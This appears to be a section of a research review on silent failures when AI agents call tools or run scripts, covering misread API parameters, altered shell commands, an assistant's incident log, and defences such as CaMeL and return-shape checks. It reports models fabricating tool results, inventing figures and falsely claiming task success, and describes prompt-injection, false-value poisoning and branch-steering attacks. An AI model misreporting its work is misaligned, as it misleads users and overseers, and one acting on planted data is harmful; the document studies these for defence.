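An API lets one program request data from another. Each request includes parameters, such as the job level to search for. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial people-search service and received a status code meaning success every time.

| Job level requested | Company size requested | People found |
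|---|---|---|
| **vp** | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| **vice_president** | 51,200 | 0 |
| **vp** | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| **vp** | Left out | 160,884 |

The service uses the term "vp" and doesn't recognise "vice_president", so the second request returned nobody. The third request had a hyphen in the size range instead of a comma, so the service ignored the range and returned the same count as with no range. If a script printed only 160,884, the model would have no reason to suspect an error. A model reading the rows might notice companies with thousands of employees, if the rows include company size.

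To find out when services behave like this, Li and colleagues ran similar comparisons on services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they sent a basic request without it, a request with a valid value, and requests with altered values, such as a synonym or a different format. They compared the number of results and the first five entries. If an altered value gave the same results as the basic request, the service had ignored it. If it gave an empty list when the valid value had returned results, the service had not recognized it. Some services interpreted the altered value correctly, which didn't count as a failure.

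Whether an altered request failed silently depended on how the vendor had published the accepted values. Some API descriptions list them in a form that software can check, while others mention them only in prose. Excluding requests whose altered values the service understood, 44 of 61 (72%) failed silently when the accepted values were only in prose, compared with none of 111 when software could check them.

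The zero is largely due to the test setup. All requests went through Monid, an intermediary that compares each request with the published description before passing it on. Monid's check caused 110 of the 111 error messages, and the vendors never received those requests. A script that calls a vendor directly might not have this protection. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They tested only cheap, read-only services, so the 72% isn't an estimate for APIs in general.

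They also examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions had at least one rule that appeared only in prose. Only 0.3% of the parameters had a list of accepted terms that appeared only in prose, the kind of rule that caused the "vice_president" failure.

Twelve models then tried to use a different people-search service. The description of its "department" parameter gives one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't recognise. They failed in 9 of 178 attempts with two other parameters, whose descriptions listed more of the accepted terms. When the researchers added the full list of departments in checkable form, the models made no such mistakes in 89 attempts. In Rai's experiment, models wrote worse scripts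 when nobody described a tool's results, whereas here the missing information was about the request.

Two further services produced no empty results of this kind. One expected standard language codes such as "en", which every model used. The other described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars. The request was valid and the reply was full, so a script that checked for errors, missing fields or an empty list would not have caught the mistake.

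Benchmarks with simulated tools are unlikely to include such faults. Li and colleagues point out that a simulator bases its replies on the documentation, and vendors don't document that their services ignore parameters they can't parse.

### What agents said about an empty result

Li and colleagues also had agents attempt the whole task, with up to four turns to call the service and answer the user. One question was how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty reply.

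In 41% of those 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In 12%, the agent gave a figure the service had not returned, such as a claim that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. When the service returned real rows, the agents did not claim that no such people existed, so the empty replies caused the false negatives, rather than a general habit of overclaiming.

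Most answers included a caveat. One agent reported zero results but added that the database might be incomplete or that the department value might need to change. This caveat is honest, but it leaves the user to solve the problem without access to the service.

The models varied widely around these averages. In 9 of its 10 runs, one model denied that such people existed, and it never hedged. Another produced 8 of the roughly 11 invented figures.

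Agents tried a different value before answering in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of them recovered. For information security staff, they tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", and got an empty list each time. The service files these staff under "it", and synonyms of the user's phrase don't lead to that value because it names a broader department. The empty lists didn't show how close a guess was or which parameter was wrong.

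It is too strong a general rule to say, as Li and colleagues do, that guessing synonyms cannot succeed when a model has never seen the vocabulary. The same service accepts "hr" for human resources, which a model could easily guess. The published retries all concern security staff, engineers or verified email addresses, so they don't test such a case. There are only seven of these retry sequences, and the 94 runs are by definition those that ended empty, so the recovery rate of zero is based on little data.

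After a search for "engineering" found nothing, the agent retried without the department filter and received 42,619,384 rows. It then tried "technology", which also returned nothing. If it had reported the unfiltered count as the number of engineers, the user would have received a wrong figure with no sign of failure. A script with the rule "if the list is empty, search again without the filter" would make this mistake whenever the filtered search returned nothing.

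All these agents called the tool directly and read the empty reply. A script that printed "0 results" would give the model much the same information, so it would probably answer similarly. But if a script printed only the total staff of ten departments, a department name the service didn't recognise would add zero to the total unnoticed, like West's empty list in the sales example.

### Commands that change before they run

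A correct request can also change after the model has written it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the commands that coding agents send to a computer's command line. Each command passes through several programs. The agent software packages it, a wrapper hands it to a shell (a program that interprets commands), and the shell starts another program, which interprets its part of the text again. Many of these steps treat quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks as special characters, so the command can change along the way.

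The main records are 47,828 commands from Claude Code and Codex, which six developers at one company used on Windows over 11 weeks. Rerunning the commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers sent each one through the same steps but replaced the final program with one that only reported the text it received. They then applied the original program's rules to decide whether the meaning had changed.

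In total, 1,199 commands, or 2.5%, had changed. All of these were among the 11,982 commands with features that put them at risk, such as backslashes, quotation marks or long text. With Claude Code's tool for the Bash shell, 12.0% of the at-risk commands changed. This is the paper's headline figure, but it is not a share of all commands. For scripts, it is probably more relevant than the overall 2.5%, because at-risk commands include those that carry code.

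The most common change in Claude Code's Bash commands merged two backslashes into one. Of the 663 commands that ran in this altered form, 535 (80.7%) ran without any reported error. To see how this could affect an agent's script, suppose the model writes a line that counts how often a report mentions North:

```python
print(len(re.findall("\\bNorth\\b", report)))
```

In this search pattern, `\\b` marks the edge of a word, so "Northern" doesn't match "North". If an earlier step merges the two backslashes into one, Python interprets `\b` as a backspace character. The script then searches for "North" between two backspaces, finds no matches, and prints 0 without raising an exception.

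The script that runs may therefore differ from the one the model wrote. The model's context still holds the correct version, so neither the model checking its own code nor an auditor reading the script in the message log would find the error.

Yang and colleagues showed how easily such failures are attributed to the wrong cause. Human annotators traced 56 of 102 commands that had failed with an error to the steps between the model and the program. A judge model that read the whole record at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model and none of the 56 to those steps. Two other judging methods correctly attributed 25 and 29 of the 56 to those steps, but they also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to them.

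The judges saw the command as the model wrote it and the resulting error, but not the text the program received, so they could not tell whether the command had changed in between. When a program reports an unclosed quotation mark, the obvious conclusion is that the model left out the closing one. A developer who trusted such a judge might replace a model that was writing correct commands.

In the production records, the researchers traced 306 failures with parsing errors to altered commands. The agents recovered from 162 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and did not retry the other 114.

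In a separate test, 13 models had to save a change to a software project with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but later steps altered the message. The intended message was saved in 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent claimed success anyway. In another test, showing agents both the command they had sent and the one that arrived made no significant difference, but repairing the faulty step helped. The models in that test were fairly old, so newer ones might make better use of the information.

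The rates depend heavily on the setup. On Linux, when the agent software passed each command to the shell as a single unit, none of the 4,012 commands from nine developers changed, nor did any of another 161,214 from Codex users outside the main group. Anthropic and OpenAI run the scripts for programmatic calling in their own environments, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

The risk is greater for developers who build their own version and send scripts through a command line. In one test on Linux, the software typed short Python programs into an interactive shell. Of the 1,118 programs with an exclamation mark in a sensitive position, 1,113 changed.

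Even if the script arrives intact, a tool may alter its input. MCP servers are the programs that make tools available to agents, and 10 of 22 changed at least one test input. One server, which fetches web pages, changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, in which part of a personal assistant had failed while every automated indicator still looked normal. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The assistant is built on OpenClaw and has run on one Mac since March. It has about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information, keep notes and send summaries to its owner.

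| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment** | 1 | Code that worked on the development machine failed on the Mac |
| **Wrong assumption** | 4 | A program expected a fixed number of lines from a model, and the model left one out |
| **Swallowed or diluted error** | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| **Fabrication** | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
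| **Omitted step or blocked diagnosis** | 8 | The owner built and registered a job but never scheduled it |

One swallowed error was in the audit meant to catch such problems. Its summary counted only checks with the status "fail", but checks that crashed had the status "error". The audit therefore printed "all invariants hold" although some checks had never finished. The sales script had the same flaw, since it recorded North's failure and then printed only the winner.

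Wu later found 67 checks that had done nothing for months. The audit looked for each check's code in one field, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name, so the audit ran an empty program each time and recorded a pass. Wu noticed the fault when a new check still passed after Wu had deliberately broken something to test it.

The fabrication incident began when a damaged character in collected text caused a request to a model to fail. A script wrote the error to standard output, and the next stage of the job read everything there as data. A second model, asked to find trends, received lines such as "HTTP Error 400" and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent the analysis to the owner as a routine report.

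The most important repair was to send error messages to standard error. The model could see the error in this incident, but it was unlabeled and mixed in with text that was supposed to be data. Anthropic's programmatic calling passes tool errors to a script in the same form. If the script prints a batch of replies without checking them, a model could misread an error message as content.

In the longest failure, macOS blocked a backup for 60 days. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the software recorded as normal. As with the people-search services, an empty result didn't necessarily mean there was nothing to find.

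The owner noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output, for instance because a summary seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 automated tests detected almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught early would not have counted as silent. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the audit, as it stood beforehand, would have fully caught none of them. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again.

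The shares and durations come from one deployment with one owner, so they are weak evidence about other systems. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude had also helped build the assistant and drafted the paper. Most of the faulty code was permanent software. When a script runs only once, nobody has two months of output in which to notice an error.

### What developers report about their own models

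With each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and its behaviour in tests. Some of these tests check whether the model reports failures honestly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists tests called "uncritically reporting flawed results" and "code summary honesty", and states that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the later Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Each model had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

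This is a large improvement, and it suggests that recent models would usually report a failure that appears in a printout. However, the failures in that test were in the material the model had to summarise, so the test didn't measure what a model would write if its own script had removed the failures.

In other findings, Claude Opus 4.8 reported work it hadn't done. Its system card lists five ways the model falls short of human researchers and labels two of them "Fabrication". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card, thezvi mentions that the model claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't, and that it made up a verification.

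Models have also invented entire tool results. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, earlier Claude models often wrote out a call to a database or command line they didn't have, followed by a result. On Anthropic's test of this situation, Claude Mythos Preview avoided the error 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

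A model can also leave out results it has read. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) describes an older test in which Anthropic gave the model fake search results that the user could not see. The model sometimes lied by omission when the subject was Anthropic.

To estimate deception in realistic conversations for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took a sample of ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the replies. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, reads the results as showing far fewer fabricated tool results and partial answers presented as complete, but more overconfident answers. OpenAI warns that the estimates are probably biased.

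They have also been hard to check against actual use. The earlier card's estimates of prohibited content came from a similar procedure, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company has since changed the method too much to validate those estimates fairly.

OpenAI replayed parts of its employees' coding-agent sessions with GPT-5.5. A monitor checked for all kinds of misbehaviour, not only false reports, and rated 0.01% of the outcomes at the second-highest level of severity and none at the highest. Most of the difference from GPT-5.4 was minor, but GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. A simulator supplied any tool replies that depended on information outside the code, so the test probably contained few of the undocumented faults that Li and colleagues found in live services.

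*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The 29% is compatible with the 0.01% because Apollo designed its task to elicit lying, and most ordinary sessions contain nothing similar.

Users have reported similar behaviour in Claude Code. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects complaints that the model described output no tool had produced. In one, several tools were running at once and some calls were cancelled or seemed to return nothing. The site is unofficial and the complaints are not controlled tests, but a script that makes many calls could easily leave a model with similarly incomplete results.

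### Errors that nobody found

Complaints and incident reports include only the silent errors that somebody later noticed, so they can't provide an error rate and they misrepresent which errors are common. Suppose a system produces 100 silent errors. Half lead to odd answers, such as a company with no sales at all, and half lead to plausible ones, such as the wrong region in first place. If users notice 80% of the odd answers and 10% of the plausible ones, the records will contain 40 errors of the first kind and 5 of the second, and plausible errors will seem rare even though they were half the total.

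The recorded durations are misleading for a similar reason. Wu acknowledges that the study omits failures that were still hidden when it ended. The assistant had been running for only about three months, so the study could not have included an error that takes a year to notice, and the true maximum may be far longer than 60 days.

The other two studies avoid much of this problem. Li and colleagues created the bad requests themselves, and Yang and colleagues checked recorded commands whether or not anyone had complained. But neither study counts wrong final answers in everyday use. Some altered commands might not have affected the result, and the queries a service misreads might be ones that real users seldom send. OpenAI's monitor also examines sessions without waiting for complaints, but it checks for misbehaviour, so a session in which a model honestly reports a wrong total would probably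 not be flagged.

With programmatic calling, a developer could measure the rate of silent errors directly, because the host application handles most of the tool results. The developer would pick runs at random, recalculate each answer from the stored results, and repeat some of the queries to catch replies that were incomplete. If 300 runs contained no silent error, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Repeating a query would not catch a service that omits the same rows both times, so the developer would need a second source for the data in at least some of the runs.

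## Security studies of hostile tool results handled by scripts

The faulty results described so far were mostly accidents or researchers' imitations of them. Someone who controls part of what a tool returns, such as a product listing or a web page, can also plant bad data on purpose. If that data stays out of the model's context, instructions hidden in it can't steer the model, but false values can change what the script calculates or does without the model seeing them.

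### Hidden instructions and false values

Suppose a company asks an agent to order 500 desk lamps from the cheapest of three suppliers. Avery charges $11.90 per lamp, Birch $12.40 and Cole $14.00. The agent's script fetches the three listings, compares the prices, places the order, and prints the chosen supplier and price.

Cole could hide a sentence in its product description telling AI agents to choose Cole. This attack, called prompt injection, places instructions in material a model will read to try to get the model to follow them. Under direct calling, the model would read the description along with the price and might follow the instruction. The script reads only the price, so the hidden sentence has no effect and Avery gets the order.

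Cole could instead list the lamp at $9.00 and charge $14.00 on the invoice. The script would then choose Cole, and the company would pay $1,050 more than Avery would have charged. *SPA* (2026) makes the same point about bank transfers. An attacker who can supply the account number doesn't have to give the model any instructions.

Direct calling might not prevent this, because $9.00 is a believable price for a lamp. But the listing might also contain reviews from customers complaining about their bills, and a model that read them might hold off. The script ignores the reviews for the same reason it ignores the hidden instruction.

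### How hostile text can still reach the model

The protection against hidden instructions covers only text that the script doesn't print. Two of Anthropic's sample scripts print text from tool results, one a short file in full and the other the last ten error lines of a server log. If an outsider wrote any of that text, the model reads it just as it would if it had called the tool directly. A model that inspects a few records before writing its script is exposed in the same way.

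An attacker can also try to influence the model's code through the wording of error messages, because the model receives the message when a script crashes and usually writes a new script in response. Keeping the tool's text out of error messages would guard against this, but it would also remove details that help the model fix the fault. In the sales example, the JSON converter's error message left out the reason for North's timeout, and it would leave out an attacker's words too.

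Hostile text can also do harm without reaching the model. Anthropic warns that tool results are strings that can contain code or commands, and advises developers to validate data from outside sources. Such text is dangerous when a script runs it as code instead of treating it as data. This kind of validation would not catch Cole's $9.00, which is an ordinary number.

### Attacks on direct calling and on scripts

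Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared scripts with direct tool calls on ten MCP servers, using three OpenAI models and 34 tasks. Without attacks, scripts used fewer tokens and less time and completed tasks about as well. They did worse on some three-server tasks, typically because the script lacked a necessary branch. An agent calling tools directly could sometimes correct such a mistake along the way.

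The researchers then identified 16 classes of attack on the script design and grouped them into five phases.

| Phase | Classes | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding tools** | 2 | Mislead the model through the names of files or tools |
| **Writing the script** | 2 | Influence the code through hostile text or error messages |
| **Running the script** | 3 | Get a tool result to run as code, alter a command or query, or disguise harmful content |
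| **Returning the result** | 3 | Supply false values, misleading structures or false permissions |
| **Effects on the computer** | 6 | Run arbitrary code, steal data, exhaust resources or try to leave the sandbox |

Cole's false price belongs to the phase of returning the result. Felendler and colleagues call this class "semantic poisoning of decision state".

They tested four attacks on a small database with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old. Two of the attacks used misleading descriptions of files or tools, which the model reads under either design, and these succeeded against both designs. The researchers report that the other two succeeded only against scripts. In one, a tool returned the wrong person's key number. The script put the number into a valid query, and a user who asked which doors one employee could open received another employee's list. In the other, the text of an error message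 led the agent to create an unauthorised administrator account.

The evidence that direct calling resists these two attacks is weak. The paper gives no success rates for either design, and it doesn't explain why a model that read the wrong key number would doubt it. Felendler and colleagues argue that the error-message attack depends on the agent automatically rewriting and rerunning its code. But the error message also enters the context under direct calling, and the model could act on it by calling another tool.

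The researchers proposed defences that check the code before it runs, restrict what it can do, and use a separate model to look for hidden instructions and for results that don't fit the request. These defences blocked all four attacks in every trial. The researchers did not test them against attackers who knew about them, and don't report how often they blocked harmless results. It is also unclear how the defences would detect a wrong key number in general, since the code looks correct and the list of doors is a plausible answer.

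Rai reports success rates from a small pilot alongside the main comparison of scripts and direct calls. One model, Qwen, attempted six tasks while tool results contained hidden instructions, in 108 runs with direct calls and 108 with scripts. The attacks succeeded in 16 of the direct-call runs (14.8%) and 10 of the script runs (9.3%), and only one style of attack worked. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, especially since the runs repeated the same six tasks and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

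When a small model first chose the agent's tools, as in part of the main study, no attack succeeded. Rai says this was largely because the agent no longer had the tools the attacker needed. Screening tool results with a small model roughly halved the attack success rate for both direct calls and scripts, and blocked none of 343 harmless calls. However, Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence.

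As in the main study, Rai scored only changes to the mock company's records. The pilot therefore tests whether scripts protect against hidden instructions, but not how vulnerable they are to false values.

### CaMeL, a system that isolates the planning model

In programmatic tool calling, the model can print any tool result it wants to read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), prevents the planning model from doing so. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

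1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, without showing the results to the planning model.
3. If the program needs something from free text, such as Bob's email address from a set of messages, it passes the text to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies and allows or refuses the call.

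An instruction hidden in the messages might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The labels are meant to limit the damage from wrong values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a quarantined model reads Alice's private notes together with an attacker's email and copies the notes into the reply. The program would then send the notes to the attacker, unless a policy blocks the reply because the attacker isn't allowed to read them.

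Labels are less useful against false data because they record where a price came from, not whether it is correct. All three lamp prices come from suppliers, so a policy against acting on suppliers' data would block every order. Restricting the form of an answer also doesn't make it true. In an example from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the agent uses the quarantined model only to check whether a project has the name the user gave. Deceptive content can still produce a wrong "yes", and the agent then gives someone access to the wrong project.

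The interpreter can also fail to track how false data affects a program. Suppose the program contains the line "if Cole is cheapest, set the supplier to Cole". The name "Cole" comes from the trusted program, so it may keep a trusted label even though the program chose it based on an untrusted price. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels values chosen this way as untrusted.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call such attacks branch steering. The attacker can't add an action to the plan but uses false data to select one already there. They tested this on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for these agents often include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement containing a fake one could lead the agent to a malicious website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits the harm by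 allowing only websites that fit the user's request and the deployment's policy. In the lamp example, this would allow Cole's website.

### What isolation costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects how well agents complete ordinary tasks. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others, and added a description of the return shape to every tool. Even with these descriptions, CaMeL lowered success on 112 tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

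Most of the failures occurred because the plan was fixed in advance. When a tool result showed that another step was needed, the program could take that step only if the planning model had anticipated it.

Some failures involved no attacker and resembled silent data errors. When an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The main agent's program, written before this reply existed, continued with the wrong data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "unchecked scope substitution".

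A program by Claude Fable 5, which the paper prints in full, shows how the same mistake can occur in code. The task was to list the sensors on a chiller at a site called MAIN. If MAIN is missing from the list of sites, the program uses the first site on the list. A later check compares the sensor names in the answer with those the tool returned, but doesn't check the site. The program also has the quarantined model report whether it has enough information, but ignores that field and uses only the written answer, which is supposed to mention any missing information. The program does not seem to have needed the substitute site in the paper's run.

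Peters-Gill and colleagues left out 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, for example because the database didn't cover the requested dates. Their scores depended on how the model reported the failure. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring task completion, but these tasks could have shown whether isolated agents report that data is missing.

Retrying after a failure can also weaken the isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a leak in CaMeL's practice of retrying failed plans. Whether a step fails can depend on protected data, so a series of failures can gradually reveal that data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of CaMeL that never retries, which closes the leak but removes a chance to recover from failures.

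CaMeL blocked nearly all hidden instructions. Across 949 attack trials per model on another benchmark, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell to zero when the researchers also prevented agents from putting tool results into their instructions to one another. CaMeL made less difference for the stronger models. Without it, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger attacks.

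### Recovering without reading the data

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent designed to keep the isolation and still be able to recover. Baya writes a complete program before it reads anything from the live site. It tests the program on simulated replies, including failed requests and empty results. A separate process then runs the program on the live site.

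If the program fails, the planning model receives a restricted error message and can revise the code up to three times. The message might identify "category" as a filter the site rejected, but it must not repeat any text from the site's pages or users. The program can also report how many results it found without revealing their contents, and it distinguishes an empty search from a timeout. This gives the model some of the information missing from the sales script's printout, while giving an attacker little opportunity to insert text.

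The approach depends on an interface that the researchers built by hand for each website. The protection would fail if one of the interface's error messages repeated a user's text, and the researchers assume that this doesn't happen.

On 581 tasks with three models, Baya succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an agent that had the same interface documentation but read each result before choosing its next step. So isolation doesn't always reduce task completion. Baya's lead ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and Chow and colleagues don't measure how much of it came from the retries. Baya also cost about twice as much per task ($0.70 against $0.34) and took almost four times as long (327 seconds against 87).

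In the security tests, hidden instructions never influenced Baya, but they influenced an intermediate step in 16.2% of cases for the agent that read each result. Attacks on that agent achieved their final goal with only one of the six combinations of model and website, in 5.6% of cases. Chow and colleagues say Baya isn't meant to prevent harm from false information, such as a seller tricking an agent into buying a counterfeit product, which resembles Cole's false price.

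Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL checks the program before any tool runs. It can verify, for example, that the program always gets approval before a risky action, and it sends a program that fails the check back for repair. For the lamps, such a rule could require the buyer's approval before the script places an order. The buyer would still see only "Cole, $9.00" unless the approval request also included something to compare it with, such as the price on Cole's last invoice.

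## Tests of ways to make hidden failures visible

The buyer in the lamp example can question Cole's $9.00 price only by comparing it with another. The sales script likewise gives the model one line about the winner and nothing to compare it with. A better script fixes much of this, but other faults need a check outside the script, and researchers have tested most of these checks only under direct tool calling.

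### A repaired sales script

The invented version below treats error text as an error, compares the number of rows with a separate count from the database, and checks every row for a revenue field.

```python
async def query(sql):
    reply = await query_database({"sql": sql})
    if reply.startswith("Error"):
        raise ValueError(reply)
    return json.loads(reply)

totals, failed = {}, {}
for name in regions:
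    try:
        rows = await query(sales_query(name))
        expected = (await query(count_query(name)))[0]["n"]
        if not rows or len(rows) != expected:
            raise ValueError(f"{len(rows)} of {expected} rows")
        bad = [row for row in rows if "revenue" not in row]
        if bad:
            raise ValueError(f"no revenue field in {list(bad[0])}")
        totals[name] = sum(row["revenue"] for row in rows)
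    except Exception as error:
        failed[name] = str(error)

best = max(totals, key=totals.get, default="none")
print(f"Top region: {best} ({len(totals)} of {len(regions)} regions counted)")
print("Totals:", totals)
print("Not counted:", failed)
```

The handler still catches every exception, but the script now stores each error message under the region's name and prints it. With complete data, the first line is "Top region: North (5 of 5 regions counted)", followed by all five totals and an empty list of failures. The table shows what changes when something goes wrong with North.

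| Fault in North's data | First line of the printout | Reason given under "Not counted" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query times out** | West (4 of 5 regions counted) | Error: Query timeout - table lock exceeded 30 seconds |
| **Revenue field has a new name** | West (4 of 5 regions counted) | no revenue field in ['sale_id', 'net_revenue'] |
| **Reply stops at 100 rows** | West (4 of 5 regions counted) | 100 of 175 rows |
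| **Database has not loaded the quarter** | West (4 of 5 regions counted) | 0 of 0 rows |
| **Database returns last quarter's sales** | West (5 of 5 regions counted) | Nothing |

The first three reasons also point to different fixes. The model can retry the timeout, read "net_revenue" instead, or request the other 75 rows.

The script misses the last fault. Suppose North made $110,000 in the previous quarter and the database returns those sales as current. The count query reads the same old table, so the numbers match and every check passes. The line "5 of 5 regions counted" then makes a wrong answer look better supported than before. Printing the date of each region's latest sale would expose this fault, but the model would have to include that check in the script. Revenue in euros would also pass the existing checks.

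The checks can also raise false alarms. A region that opened last week may have no sales, and a sale that arrives between the two queries makes the counts differ. Because the script prints the reason for each alarm, the model can judge whether the alarm is false or query again.

The extra output adds perhaps 60 tokens, while the rows would take thousands. The count queries raise the number of calls from five to ten, and Anthropic applies its rate limits to each call a script makes. A single query that counts every region's rows would reduce the total to six. The model also has to write a longer script, unless the developer builds the checks into the tool. A script that handles untrusted sources should print a fixed phrase instead of the error text.

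### Whether models use a coverage line

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested how much it helps when a tool's message states what was left out, using cases from an assistant that searches a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents from 1920, but the search tool returned 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries compared this message with one that began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", and made similar changes for other omissions. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered the same questions from both versions.

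With the new wording, the share of answers claiming too much fell from 62% to 0% where the tool had cut a list short, from 100% to 8% where it had searched only part of a document, and from 100% to 20% where it had estimated a page number. Some of the improvement may come from instructions, because the new wording also told the model how to treat the gap, for example not to say that a term was absent. Jeffries chose these cases because the old wording was misleading, so the rates don't show how often agents overclaim in general.

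This test didn't involve a script, but the code that wrote "Found 20 document(s)" worked like a script's print statement. It reduced a larger result to a short text, and the model saw only that text. The finding therefore probably applies to scripts better than most findings do. With a script, though, the model can read the code and may remember a limit it wrote there.

Jeffries also asked three models to each verify 30 false answers about coverage, totals or estimates. The models accepted the answers in all 90 cases when given the incomplete tool text, and rejected them in all 90 when given the fuller text. A second model that reads only a script's printout would be missing the same information as the first.

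A developer can look for such omissions in advance. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare each tool's wording with what its code does. In the agent program OpenClaw, this check found a tool that reported messages outside its search window as "not found". OpenClaw's maintainers have since accepted a fix.

### Declared return shapes

Clearer text did not help with every fault. The archive numbers documents and page scans separately, but agents gave a document number as a scan number in 94% of answers even when the text labelled it as a document number. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction.

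OpenClaw's *Code Mode output* describes a working system that enforces return shapes. A tool's developer declares the exact structure of its result. OpenClaw checks each result against that declaration before passing it to the script, and the call fails if they don't match. In the sales example, a declaration that requires "revenue" would reject the result with North's renamed field before the script could substitute zero. The error message leaves out the offending value.

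The declaration must also cover failures that the tool returns as data. OpenClaw's example is a tool that lists running processes. It returns either the list or a status of "failed", and the script should check the status before it reads the list. A result whose declared forms include failure is a typed outcome. The declaration shows the model in advance that failure is possible, but OpenClaw doesn't check the script for code that handles it.

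Tools from outside MCP servers have less protection. Their errors reach the script as ordinary results with an `isError` field, and a script that never checks this field will keep running. OpenClaw is stricter about size limits and returns an error when a reply is too large for the script, never a shortened list that looks complete. It may still shorten what the script sends to the model, but it marks that output as truncated and states how many bytes are missing.

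Return shapes can save tokens as well as prevent errors. Software checks the results, so the model reads nothing extra, and a model that knows the fields can skip printing a sample first. Rai's comparison supports describing return shapes, since two of three models did much worse without the descriptions, but it did not test enforcing them. Anthropic advises developers to document the format of each result. Its strict mode, which holds a model's tool requests to a declared form, does not work with programmatic calling. Developers who want software to check requests or results would have to build that into the host application.

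Checking a result against a declared shape doesn't test whether the values are right or complete. North's 100 rows, an empty list and last quarter's sales would all pass.

### Checking a result with more queries

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a system for handling results that look valid but answer a different question. The researchers first tested 15 public APIs, mostly for scientific data and literature, by sending requests with small mistakes that an agent might make.

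Ten of the 15 APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of the 4,225 that matched the correct filter. Three APIs ignored a filter with a typo in its value, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 APIs on which the researchers could test page size returned fewer records per page than requested, without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

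A count of 2,921,148 looks like any other count, so SilentGuard needs more evidence. It relies on invariants, which are relations that must hold if the API works correctly. For a count with conditions A and B, the invariant is:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

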